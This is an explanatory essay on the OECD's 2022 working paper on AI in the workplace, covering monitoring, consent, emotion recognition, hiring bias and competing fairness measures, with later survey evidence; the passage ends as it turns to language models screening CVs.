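# The OECD's 2022 paper on the ethical risks of AI in the workplace

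## What the paper is and how it applies the OECD AI Principles

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, allocate tasks, monitor staff and rate their performance. This software can affect whether people get a job, how hard they have to work and how long they keep the job. It raises questions of privacy, discrimination and fair dismissal that employment law has dealt with for decades, and the newer question of who is responsible for a decision that AI helped to make.

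The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, published *Using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace*, a working paper by Salvi Del Pero, Wyckoff and Vourch, in July 2022. They sorted the ethical risks under the OECD's own principles for AI and reviewed what governments, employers and unions were doing about them. They concluded that existing law should be the foundation of the response, with AI-specific laws and workplace agreements to fill the gaps.

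### Origin and method

The paper was written for the OECD's employment directorate as part of a programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS), which the German labour ministry supports. It includes no original survey or experiment. Most of its material comes from about 280 published items, which include a good deal of journalism and consultancy polling alongside academic research. Many of its cases therefore come from news reports of a dismissal or a lawsuit, which show that something has happened but not how often it happens.

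The paper also draws on two meetings with experts. Participants included representatives of Microsoft, IBM, Unilever and Pymetrics, which sells hiring tests. The British and German union federations also took part, along with academics, a US discrimination regulator and the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), through which unions put their views to the organisation. The policy half of the paper draws on a database of more than 700 national AI initiatives and on interviews held in 2021 with contacts in national delegations, stakeholder groups and international organisations.

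The opinions in an OECD working paper are its authors' own, and the OECD asks readers not to report them as the official views of the organisation or its members. The OECD AI Principles, which the paper applies, have a higher standing because governments adopted them.

### Five principles, four headings

OECD governments adopted the non-binding OECD AI Principles in May 2019. At least eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had signed up by 2022, and the G20 drew on the Principles for its own AI principles. The OECD Principles describe "trustworthy AI", a term the paper uses almost interchangeably with "ethical" AI.

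| Principle (2019 text) | What those responsible for AI should do | Its place in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Pursue benefits for people and the planet; reduce inequalities | None: other OECD reports cover it |
| 2. Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law and human rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights | "Human rights": privacy, fairness, autonomy and dignity |
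| 3. Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; enable them to understand and challenge outcomes | Whether workers know about a system, understand its results and can contest them |
| 4. Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems working properly and safely throughout their life | Accidents, stress and the security of workers' data |
| 5. Accountability | Answer for how systems work and for respect of the other principles | Who is responsible for harm; human review; audits |

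Under these headings, the paper covers the use of AI in recruitment, in tools that assist workers, in tools that assist managers, and in personnel services such as training or healthcare plans. The same principle can apply to more than one use. Fairness, for example, is at stake when an algorithm chooses who sees a job advert, and again when another algorithm rates the person who got the job.

The headings work better as a checklist than as a classification. When face-scanning software fails to recognise a courier and the platform then locks that courier out, the problem involves both fairness and recourse. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues accept that the concerns overlap and that some of them conflict. An employer who wants to test a system for bias may need personal data that employers are not allowed to collect under privacy rules.

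They leave out the first principle because other AI-WIPS reports deal with automation, skills and the labour market. They do mention in the introduction that AI may put jobs at risk and widen inequality. But the omission makes the paper narrower than its subtitle, which refers to "the main ethical risks". For many workers, the main risk is losing their job. In a response to the OECD's annual *Employment Outlook*, TUAC (2023) quoted the OECD's finding that three in five workers worried about AI replacing their jobs within ten years.

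The OECD's later work on the subject kept the language of trustworthy AI but widened the scope. The 2023 *Employment Outlook* covered the number and quality of jobs, skills, regulation and bargaining, and called for a coherent policy framework and social dialogue between employers and unions. *Using AI in the workplace*, a 2024 OECD policy paper with nearly the same title as the 2022 paper, also aims at trustworthy AI and identifies gaps in policy. It lists automation and inequality alongside data collection and work intensity, and estimates that the occupations at highest risk of automation make up about 27% of employment in OECD countries.

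A more recent OECD brief, *The employment impact of AI* (December 2026), uses surveys in 14 countries and reports no widespread job displacement so far, though early-career and low-skilled workers appear to face a larger risk.

### What counts as AI, and what counts as management

The paper uses the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence its environment. The system takes in data from machines or people, turns the data into a model, and uses the model to work out options. The model may come from machine learning, in which software derives patterns from examples, or a person may build it by hand. Because it includes hand-built models, the definition is broad and could arguably cover a score that a personnel department computes from weights it picked itself.

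Algorithmic management is the full or partial automation of a manager's functions, such as directing, evaluating and disciplining workers, through AI or other digital tools. Researchers coined the term for platform work, such as ride-hailing and food delivery, where an app does much of the supervising. They now also apply it to warehouses, shops, hotels and factories.

AI use at work and algorithmic management overlap, but each can occur without the other. A translator who has an AI program write first drafts works with AI, but no algorithm manages that translator. A warehouse program that issues a warning whenever a worker pauses for more than a fixed number of minutes does part of a supervisor's job, but it needs only a timer. A law that covers only AI could miss the warehouse program, although the worker feels the same pressure whether or not it uses AI.

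Full automation of management was rare when the paper was written, according to a 2021 study by the researcher Wood that it cites. On platforms, an app commonly told workers what to do, but workers could generally override it, although they sometimes had to explain why. Evaluation was the most automated function. Systems turned customer ratings or biometric readings into scores, which human managers then interpreted. The paper gives a technical and a legal reason why employers stopped short of full automation. Nobody could model everything that a manager has to take into account, and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. The technical reason reflects the software of the time, while the legal one applies however good the software gets.

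### Risks without a balance, and without a human baseline

Salvi Del Pero and colleagues take a risk-management perspective, which means looking for possible harms early to prevent them. They mention benefits, such as robots that take over dangerous tasks, but do not weigh them or try to judge whether AI makes workplaces better or worse overall.

Later OECD surveys fill part of this gap. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) reports on surveys of employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Both groups were generally very positive about AI's effects on performance and working conditions, but they also had concerns, including job loss. Training and worker consultation were associated with better outcomes. According to the OECD's 2024 paper, four in five workers said AI had improved their performance, and three in five said it had made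 work more enjoyable.

TUAC objected that these results are probably skewed positive because the surveys covered two sectors, workers answered online, and only people still employed at the firm after it introduced AI could take part. The last limitation is the most serious because it excluded anyone AI had displaced. TUAC also noted that workers managed by AI reported very different experiences from managers and from workers who develop or maintain AI. An average across these groups is a poor guide to the risks in the 2022 paper, since most of them fall on the people being managed.

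The paper also does not claim that AI is ethically riskier than human management, which would be hard to show given the record of human managers. It cites a meta-analysis of thirty years of hiring experiments in the United States, in which white applicants were 36% more likely to get a callback than equally qualified African Americans and 24% more likely than Latinos. The gap barely changed between 1989 and 2015. An algorithm could improve on such a process without being very good.

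*Using Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* claims that AI can "extend and systematize ethical failings". The claim is about how errors spread, so it can hold even where a system makes no more errors than people do. Suppose recruiters at ten firms each turn away a tenth of the good candidates, each for different reasons. A good candidate rejected by one firm will probably be accepted by another. If all ten firms buy the same program, and it also turns away a tenth of the good candidates, the error rate stays the same but the same people are rejected everywhere.

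Whether systematic bias in an algorithm is worse than a recruiter's prejudice also depends on who can detect it. A prejudiced interviewer often shows some sign of the prejudice, but according to the paper, an algorithm gives the rejected person no such signal. An investigator with access to the program and its data, however, can test it far more thoroughly than anyone can test the private judgement of ten recruiters, so it matters who gets that access.

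### Do general principles fit the workplace?

Governments wrote the Principles for the economy and society in general. The paper states, but does not argue, that the Principles "can be directly applied" to AI at work, and its structure depends on this claim.

The Principles are not binding. They assign duties to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in building, deploying or running a system. This includes both an employer and its software supplier, but the text divides responsibility between them only according to "their roles" and the context. A bigger difficulty is the employer's power over workers. The third principle calls for clear information so that people can understand a system's outcome and challenge it, but an employee who understands the outcome may still keep quiet because the employer can dismiss them. *Using Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* recognises this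 problem in its discussion of data collection, where it says that a worker's consent is not equivalent to a customer's because refusal may have consequences. This is a sound point, but it comes from labour scholarship and data protection guidance rather than the Principles.

The Principles do address work. The second lists "internationally recognised labour rights", which are usually understood to include the rights to organise and to bargain collectively. Those rights exist because employees are weak on their own. The third explicitly mentions the workplace. OECD governments strengthened the coverage of work when they revised the Principles in May 2024. The new text, which is still non-binding, includes risks to labour rights among those that AI actors should manage, and it replaces "capacity for human determination" with human agency and oversight.

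Non-binding principles can also support a complaint made under binding law. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, a company whose software analysed job applicants' faces in video interviews. The group argued that HireVue's practices were deceptive under US law and failed to meet the OECD AI Principles, which governments had already agreed on and which the group cited as a minimum standard. HireVue later dropped the facial analysis.

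So "directly applied" is too strong. The Principles give governments, employers and unions a common list of questions to ask about a workplace system, but many of the answers have to come from employment law and bargaining. The AI-WIPS programme seems to have worked on the same assumption. On its ethics page, the OECD says the work ultimately aims to produce a set of standards and safeguards for AI in the workplace that would build on the Principles. These would hardly be necessary if the Principles were enough.

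### How many firms use AI

The 2022 paper had little comparable evidence to draw on about how common AI was in the workplace. National surveys in Canada, Denmark, France and Korea had found that between 2 and 11% of firms used it, and that large firms were two to six times more likely to use it. ChatGPT came out a few months after the paper.

Adoption has since risen fast. OECD (2026) figures put the share of firms using AI at 8.7% in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. In 2025 it was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones. The OECD's estimate covers enterprises with ten or more employees and counts those with 250 or more as large, according to Gibson's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Some countries are well above the average. In Finland, 55% of enterprises used AI in spring 2026, 17 percentage points more than a year earlier,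 according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The older range comes from four countries and the newer average from many more, so the two do not form one series, but adoption has clearly risen.

The level of AI use is less certain, because estimates depend heavily on who is asked and what counts as use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The estimates in the 2022 paper also vary widely. In a 2021 McKinsey survey it cites, 56% of respondents reported AI in at least one business function, several times what the national surveys had found.

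The share of firms that use AI on their own staff would be more relevant to the risks in the paper. The paper has two rough estimates of this share, 8% of respondents in the 2021 McKinsey survey and 17% of organisations in a 2019 survey by the consultancy Gartner. The newest general figures do not replace them. Tilo (2026), in *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms*, mentions human resources management among firms' uses of AI, but only as one item under business administration, along with forecasting and drafting documents. These statistics count a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertising copy as an adopter, but exclude one that disciplines its warehouse staff with a simple timer.

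## Surveillance, autonomy and safety at work

The OECD has since surveyed firms about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, with or without AI, so a warehouse timer counts. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the polling company Ipsos surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in six countries between June and August 2024. In the United States, 90% of the managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

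The countries differ far more in what firms do with the software. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, gives these figures from the survey:

| What the software does | US firms | Firms in the four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitors the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Rewards good performance | 83% | 13% |
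| Sanctions poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Ranks staff on a leaderboard that colleagues can see | 50% | 7% |

Stan attributes the gap between the United States and Europe to regulation, and reports that the OECD does too. But in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief on the survey, the OECD lists regulation as only one of several things that can keep such tools out, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and the dialogue between them. Japan is a reason for caution about Stan's explanation, because only 1% of its firms use software to sanction poor performance, and the OECD links the country's low adoption in general to a less digitalised business sector. The figures also count each firm once, whether its software covers five workers or 5,000.

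According to Stan, most of the tools are not AI, while the OECD's brief describes them only as "not necessarily AI-powered". Employers can do a lot of monitoring without AI, which raises the question of what AI adds.

### What AI adds to supervision

Salvi Del Pero and colleagues accept that monitoring is much older than AI, citing the management theorist Frederick Taylor's 1911 work. Monitoring used to be limited by how many people human supervisors could watch at once, and AI loosens this limit. Software can combine data from network records, phone apps, location sensors, fitness trackers and face recognition. It can also process text, sound and video that somebody previously had to read, listen to or watch.

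AI can infer things about workers that nobody recorded. Variation in heart rate, for example, gives clues to a worker's emotional and physical endurance. An employer might hand out wristbands to protect people's health and later, perhaps without meaning to, let the readings influence a decision about who can cope with a promotion. This kind of inference is the hardest to guard against, because a worker who keeps an illness from a manager cannot control what can be inferred from the data.

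Sales of monitoring software grew quickly when people began working from home during the pandemic. One supplier, ActivTrak, went from 50 client companies to 800 in March 2020. Some products took frequent webcam photos of workers and displayed them in a shared online space, and others recorded emails that workers wrote but never sent. These examples again come from press reports, and little of what they describe needs AI, since ordinary software can store photos and draft emails.

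### Privacy, autonomy and dignity in a call centre

The 2022 paper discusses privacy, autonomy and dignity close together, and describes two threats to dignity. Intimate data can violate it, and workers can lose it when software leaves them no room for judgement. Separating the three concepts makes a system easier to assess. Privacy is about what the employer knows, autonomy is about what the worker may decide, and dignity is about how the employer treats the worker.

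Salvi Del Pero and colleagues mention devices that score the emotion in a call-centre agent's voice and alert agents that they need to calm down. The agent loses privacy because the employer learns, or thinks it learns, that the agent was upset, even if the agent hid it from the customer. The agent also loses autonomy if keeping the score up rules out being firm with an abusive caller, and dignity if the employer trusts the program's score over the agent's own account of their feelings.

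The losses of privacy, autonomy and dignity need different remedies. Deleting the recordings the next day would protect the agent's privacy, but the agent would still have to work for a good score. Showing the score only to the agent would restore most of their autonomy. Protecting their dignity requires someone who will listen to their side and can change the result.

Researchers regularly question the science behind emotion recognition, because the way people express feelings depends on the situation and the culture. A program that misreads emotions reveals little about the worker, but it is insulting, and it costs the worker money if pay depends on the readings. Better accuracy would make pay fairer, but it would also make the program much more intrusive.

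British call centres already use something close to this example. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025. They found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that rates the sentiment of the call. Union representatives at eight call centres told them that these ratings could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. Managers and software developers say the software analyses only the technical content of a call. The representatives doubt this, and worry that tone or accent also affects the score.

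Union representatives hear more from unhappy members than from contented ones, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Feelings about the software were less negative where agents could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it, which fits the point about dignity well. In another British case, workers at Co-op Legal Services described the AI scoring of every customer call as "oppressive and dystopian", according to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026).

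### Consent, and what can replace it

Workers cannot consent to monitoring they do not know about. The OECD's 2022 paper cites a 2016 survey by the software firm QuickBooks, in which 45% of employees whose employer had tracked them by GPS suspected that the tracking ran 24 hours a day, and 20% said the employer had switched it on without warning. Several US states, including Connecticut, Delaware and New York, require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, but notice does not give workers the right to refuse it.

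A worker may also agree to one use of data, such as training, and the employer may then use it for another, such as dismissal. This is called function creep. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes call centres that used the same kind of AI feedback in different ways. Some employers used it purely for coaching, and workers took up the suggestions that made sense to them. Others fed it directly into performance evaluations, often without the context of the call. Data protection principles require an employer to specify a purpose and keep to it, but a breach is hard to notice because nothing changes on the worker's screen when a manager starts using coaching scores to decide whose contract to renew.

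Even a worker who knows about the monitoring and its purpose may not be free to refuse. The argument in the 2022 paper runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent to data collection counts only if a person can refuse without suffering for it.
2. Workers depend on their employer, who can make refusal costly.
3. So an individual worker's consent to monitoring is rarely free.

The paper's examples are mostly American. Employees who turn down AI-led wellness programmes sometimes lose their employer-provided health insurance. One woman sued her employer, alleging that it had fired her for uninstalling an app that tracked her movements all day. Fear of consequences is enough to undermine consent, even if the employer threatens nobody. Many workers "consent" by signing an employment contract or logging in to a computer, when the only alternative is not to have the job.

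Some workers depend on their employer more than others. An engineer with three other job offers can refuse things that a temporary warehouse worker cannot, so the conclusion has to be "rarely" rather than "never".

A more serious objection is that employers often do not need consent. The GDPR also lets them process data to carry out a contract, to meet a legal duty, or to pursue a legitimate interest that the worker's own interests do not outweigh. A haulage company that is legally required to record its drivers' hours does not need their permission. The consent argument therefore shows only that a worker's signature cannot justify monitoring, not that monitoring is wrong. The employer still has to show that the monitoring is necessary and goes no further than it has to.

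Employers can also seek agreement from workers' representatives. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues give examples from three countries. Italian employers need the representatives' prior agreement to install monitoring tools, except for tools that workers use to do their job and for attendance records. The exception for work tools could be large, since the laptop or headset someone works with is often also used to monitor them. German employers must show a legitimate interest, and can process employees' data on the basis of collective agreements. French employers must consult representatives and notify staff, which is a weaker requirement because they can ignore what the representatives say.

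Collective agreement deals with the problem of dependence better than individual consent, because a union can refuse without exposing any one worker. But it also binds workers who disagree with the union, and it doesn't help where there is no union or works council (a body that staff elect to represent them). Pannini and Benassi found that many employers consulted only after deciding to adopt the software. In the OECD's employer survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* points out that these firms mainly consulted managers.

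A laboratory experiment in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) illustrates what earlier consultation could achieve. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, in which changes to the system's design affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they believed would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

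Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite the experiment as finding that consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. That overstates the result, because participants only judged that the agreed design would do this, and no firm installed it and measured the effects. The experiment also covered one industry in a country where works councils have strong legal rights, and Milanez calls for larger studies in other sectors and countries. It does show that the interests of workers and employers are not always opposed.

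### How monitoring changes the work

When workers' pay or jobs depend on a measurement, they try to score well on it. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues argue that workers then neglect whatever the software does not track, and that their own judgement gradually counts for less. They give the example of doctors under pressure to follow a diagnostic program's advice to meet efficiency targets, despite the program's shortcomings. They acknowledge that the evidence was preliminary in 2022.

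A call-centre worker in the Philippines described the effect in a Rest of World report republished by Scroll.in. In a previous job without AI, the worker answered at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift, and now answers that many before lunch. An AI assistant looks up information about the caller and makes suggestions, which the worker finds helpful. "But I have to please the AI," the worker said, because no call may last longer than the five to seven minutes allowed. Under the employer's target, the worker spends the time the assistant saves on answering more calls.

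The paper's examples of delivery drivers show how the same pressure can become dangerous. The delivery company UPS checks that drivers fasten their seatbelts, but according to a 2015 article that the paper cites, many drivers buckled the belt behind their backs to save time at each stop. The sensor in the buckle still registers the belt as fastened, so drivers could meet the company's measures of both safety and speed while unprotected. Other systems penalised drivers for looking at a side mirror, or because another car had cut them off.

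Evidence on strain is much better now than it was in 2022. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, draws on the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. The survey used a probability sample of more than 36,600 people in 35 countries, according to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026). Among employees in the EU, 19% said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks, and 10% that one set their working hours.

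Employees under any of these systems reported higher demands, especially on the amount and pace of work. They were also more likely to experience job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed the resources a person has to meet them, such as support or control over the work. Monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. People in strained jobs reported more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family if a program also monitored them. The combined association was larger than the separate associations for strain and monitoring would predict, though Eurofound describes the extra effect as small. Automated scheduling seemed to help people in strained jobs slightly.

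These are associations from a single survey, so they do not show that monitoring causes the strain. Firms may monitor most heavily where the work is already hard. Monitoring software is especially common in finance and transport, which have their own pressures. A Norwegian survey of workers, in a policy study from FEPS, a European think tank, is consistent with Eurofound's figures. It links algorithmic management to less autonomy, more work and higher stress, and suggests that workplace conditions affect whether these problems appear.

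Eurofound's 19% is not directly comparable with the OECD's employer survey, in which 67% of firms in the four European countries used some kind of monitoring tool. The OECD counted firms, and it included tools that record only working time. Surveys of employees also miss any monitoring that workers don't know about.

AI can also make work safer. Robots can do the dangerous work of sorting rubbish in recycling plants. In 2020 the US waste industry had 15 fatal injuries per 100,000 full-time workers, about five times the average. Monitoring systems can warn people who step too close to machinery. Train drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai line wore caps that sounded an alarm if they fell asleep, and the manufacturer claimed more than 90% accuracy. The risks in the paper include mobile robots whose movements co-workers cannot predict, and attackers who tamper with training data or break into a robot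 arm through its network connection. Employers who collect health data, locations and browsing histories also give hackers more to steal. Even a security program can add to this risk if it identifies employees by how they move a mouse, because a stolen profile of someone's movements is harder to replace than a password.

### Is the problem AI or monitoring?

Most of this evidence is about monitoring. Eurofound asked about computer programs, not AI, so nobody can say how much of the strain AI accounts for. The 34 call-centre workers interviewed for *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (2026) tended to "see through" the technology. Instead of blaming it, they explained their experience by how the firm was organised, relations between people at work and the wider economy.

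AI lets employers check more of their employees' work. Suppose a call-centre agent takes 500 calls a month and a supervisor listens to five. One bad call among those five makes up a fifth of the agent's assessment, which is unfair if the other 495 went well. If a program scores all 500, one bad call has little effect. Employers can reasonably argue that this is more consistent. But the program also monitors the 495 calls that the supervisor would not have heard, so more complete monitoring can be more oppressive even when it is fairer.

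Rules about monitoring should mostly depend on what the employer does with the software. Data protection law applies with or without AI, but it was not designed to set reasonable workloads. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with privacy rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. De Stefano was one of the experts the OECD consulted for the 2022 paper.

### HireVue and the ban on emotion recognition

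Emotion recognition is different because here AI supplies the practice itself. No employer could put a number on the mood in thousands of faces without it. The technology also had few friends among specialists. In a survey of 480 researchers by the journal *Nature*, around 65% were extremely uncomfortable with using facial recognition to assess the personality or mood of job candidates. (It also works less well for some groups than for others.)

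The Electronic Privacy Information Center tried to stop this with existing consumer law, in a complaint against HireVue that cited the OECD AI Principles. The group alleged that HireVue marketed its video assessments as more objective than personnel managers' decisions, when the assessments were in fact more likely to be biased. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues date HireVue's announcement that it would drop facial analysis to 2020, although the news report they cite is from 2021. They present the case as a success for existing law, but it is only a partial one. The announcement followed the complaint but may not have been caused by it, and HireVue's decision did not bind its competitors.

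In 2021 the Council of Europe called for a strict ban on software said to detect people's personality, feelings, mental health or engagement at work from their faces. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act that year did not go that far, and 114 civil society organisations called for emotion recognition to be added to its list of banned practices, among other things.

Since February 2025, the EU's final AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so the ban would not cover a cap that detects when a train driver is sleepy.

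The EU's ban on using biometric data to infer emotions at work would cover a program that scores the anger in a call-centre agent's voice. It does not cover a program that rates the written transcript of the same call, because text is not biometric data, and the employer could still use that rating to set the agent's bonus if it complied with other rules. The ban also does not protect the British agents whom Pannini and Benassi surveyed, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU and has no AI-specific legislation.

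## Bias in hiring and the meaning of fairness

The main risk of using AI in hiring, in the 2022 paper, is discrimination. According to the paper, a hiring system learns from past decisions, so if managers used to favour men, the system will too. The bias then spreads wherever the software is used. Applicants may never notice it, and people rarely complain about job adverts they never saw. Some US companies ended up in court because the algorithms that targeted their Facebook job adverts kept older workers from seeing them.

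The US callback experiments showed that human recruiters are biased too, and Salvi Del Pero and colleagues accept that formal rules could reduce bias. In 2023, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues wrote in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that it was still an open question whether algorithms do reduce it.

### How a system becomes biased

Amazon built a tool to help recruit software developers and other technical staff, and trained it on ten years of hiring decisions in an industry where most workers were men. The tool discriminated against women. According to *Invisible Filters* (2025), it penalised CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club". Amazon has since discontinued the tool.

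Removing each applicant's sex from the data does not solve this problem. A program that learns to imitate decisions favouring men becomes more accurate by using anything that tends to differ between men and women, such as a club, a college or a career break. These are called proxies, and if developers delete one, the program can rely more on the others. Removing applicants' sex also removes the information an employer needs to check whether the program treats women worse.

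Salvi Del Pero and colleagues separate bias in the data from bias in the design. Data can be biased because past decisions were unfair, because the sample leaves some groups out, or because the records are wrong or out of date. Design bias comes from people's choices about what the system predicts and which facts it considers. For example, a tool for recruiting programmers might consider the age at which applicants started coding. Boys have historically started earlier, so the tool may favour men even if its records are accurate. Amazon's tool arguably had both problems, since its records came from a male-dominated industry and somebody had chosen past hiring decisions as the standard for a good applicant.

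Choosing a better standard is difficult. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues examined 18 companies that sold automated assessments of job applicants. Eight built their assessments from data on the client's past and current employees, and clients generally chose what the assessments would predict, such as sales, length of service or performance reviews. Reviews can be biased against minorities, and employers have no data on how the people they rejected would have performed.

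Unrepresentative data also helps explain why face recognition works better for some people than for others. In a 2018 study that the OECD paper cites, Buolamwini and Gebru found that face-analysis programs classified men and light-skinned people more accurately than women and dark-skinned people, largely because the training pictures showed mostly white men. Some employers use face recognition to confirm workers' identities, and many Black, Asian and minority ethnic couriers for Uber Eats in the UK said that it failed to recognise them. The study does not prove them right, because it tested how well programs classify faces, not how well they match faces to known people. According to Raghavan and colleagues, many suppliers had improved their software's performance on minority groups by 2019. But a low average error rate is not enough, since a program can be right 99% of the time and still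 make most of its mistakes on one group.

### Measures of fairness

The 2022 paper lists six measures of fairness. "Unawareness" means leaving the sensitive attribute out of the data, which proxies defeat. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar results, and counterfactual fairness means that a person would get the same result if only their sex or race were different. The other measures compare groups:

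- **Demographic parity:** the tool selects the same share of each group.
- **Equalised odds:** each group has the same rate of false positives (unsuitable people whom the tool selects) and the same rate of false negatives (suitable people whom it rejects).
- **Predictive parity:** among the people selected, the same share in each group turns out to be suitable.

US regulators use a looser version of demographic parity, the four-fifths rule. It flags possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest rate for any group.

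Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool gives these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants selected | 50 | 45 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 45 | 27 |
| Share of suitable applicants selected | 90% | 54% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants selected | 10% | 36% |
| Share of those selected who are suitable (precision) | 90% | 60% |

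The tool selects 45% of the women and 50% of the men, a ratio of 0.90, so it passes the four-fifths rule. But it misses 46% of the suitable women and only 10% of the suitable men, and it selects 18 women who can't do the job. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues warn that this kind of tool, if trained mostly on data from male employees, may be very good at identifying the best men and mediocre at identifying the best women. The employer then interviews similar numbers of men and women, but is more likely to give the job to a man.

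Now suppose that only 30 of the women are suitable, and that a perfect tool selects every suitable applicant and nobody else. It satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity because it makes no mistakes. But it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of 0.60, so it fails the four-fifths rule. To pass, the employer would have to accept ten unsuitable women, turn down 13 suitable men, or do some of both.

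The rule's warning may still be correct. The employer decides what counts as suitable, often from managers' ratings, and if managers underrate women, the true number of suitable women may be higher than 30. A tool that perfectly predicts biased ratings is as biased as the ratings. Equalised odds and predictive parity can't reveal this bias because both are measured against those same ratings.

### When the measures conflict

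The paper calls the statistical definitions incompatible without giving any conditions, which is too strong. If the same share of each group is suitable, a tool can satisfy all three group measures. In the first example, it could do so by selecting 45 suitable and five unsuitable people from each group. The tool in the table fails women because it assesses them poorly, and no mathematical result makes that unavoidable.

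The conflict arises when the share of suitable people, called the base rate, differs between groups. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of suitable applicants selected and *f* the share of unsuitable applicants selected. Then:

- selection rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*
- precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Equalised odds requires a tool to select the same share of suitable applicants from both groups, and the same share of unsuitable ones. If one group has a higher proportion of suitable applicants, the groups' overall selection rates must differ, unless the tool selects suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate and so cannot tell them apart. Precision, the share of selected applicants who are suitable, must also differ unless the tool selects no unsuitable applicants or no suitable ones. For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of the men and 30 of the women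 are suitable, and the tool selects 90% of suitable and 10% of unsuitable applicants in both groups. It selects 45 suitable and five unsuitable men, for a precision of 90%, and 27 suitable and seven unsuitable women, for a precision of 79%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict between error rates and precision in 2017.

When one group has a higher proportion of suitable people than another, a hiring tool can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity only if it identifies a smaller share of the suitable people in that group.

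In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. One of their conditions is calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of people with a score of 70% are suitable. They also require that suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and that unsuitable people do too. A tool can meet all these conditions only if the same share of each group is suitable or its predictions are perfect, and it can nearly meet them only if one of those is nearly true. The theorem applies equally to scores that people assign, so it is not a reason for employers to prefer human recruiters.

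When base rates differ, someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more. Equalised odds protects suitable applicants from being overlooked because of their group. Demographic parity makes more sense to someone who doubts the employer's standard of suitability.

### The four-fifths rule as a test

Salvi Del Pero and colleagues write that most vendors of hiring algorithms apply "a de-biasing technique, called the four fifths rule", but the study they cite, by Raghavan and colleagues, does not support this. Of the 18 vendors in that study, 15 at least mentioned bias on their websites, seven discussed legal compliance or unequal outcomes in connection with their own assessments, and three named the rule. The researchers looked only at what vendors had published by April 2019, so others may have used the rule without saying so.

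The rule tests for disparity but does not remove it. HireVue and Pymetrics said that when a model failed, they removed the features most closely correlated with sex or race, or gave them less weight, and tested the model again. They said this could greatly reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy. The OECD paper, by contrast, says that fairness constraints can generally be expected to reduce accuracy.

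In the United States, an employer whose selection method fails the four-fifths rule can defend it in a legal case by arguing that the method is valid, meaning that it measures something relevant to the job, and that the business needs it. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer could have used another method with less unequal results at little cost. But US guidelines require employers to validate a method only if it has unequal results, so a vendor that makes its tool pass the rule spares its clients from having to prove that the tool works, even though a lottery among many applicants would normally pass too.

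### Experiments with language models

Most of the assessments that Raghavan and colleagues studied used questionnaires, games or videos. Employers can now also give CVs to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns from a huge amount of text, and its developers then adjust its behaviour, so it does not simply copy one employer's past decisions.

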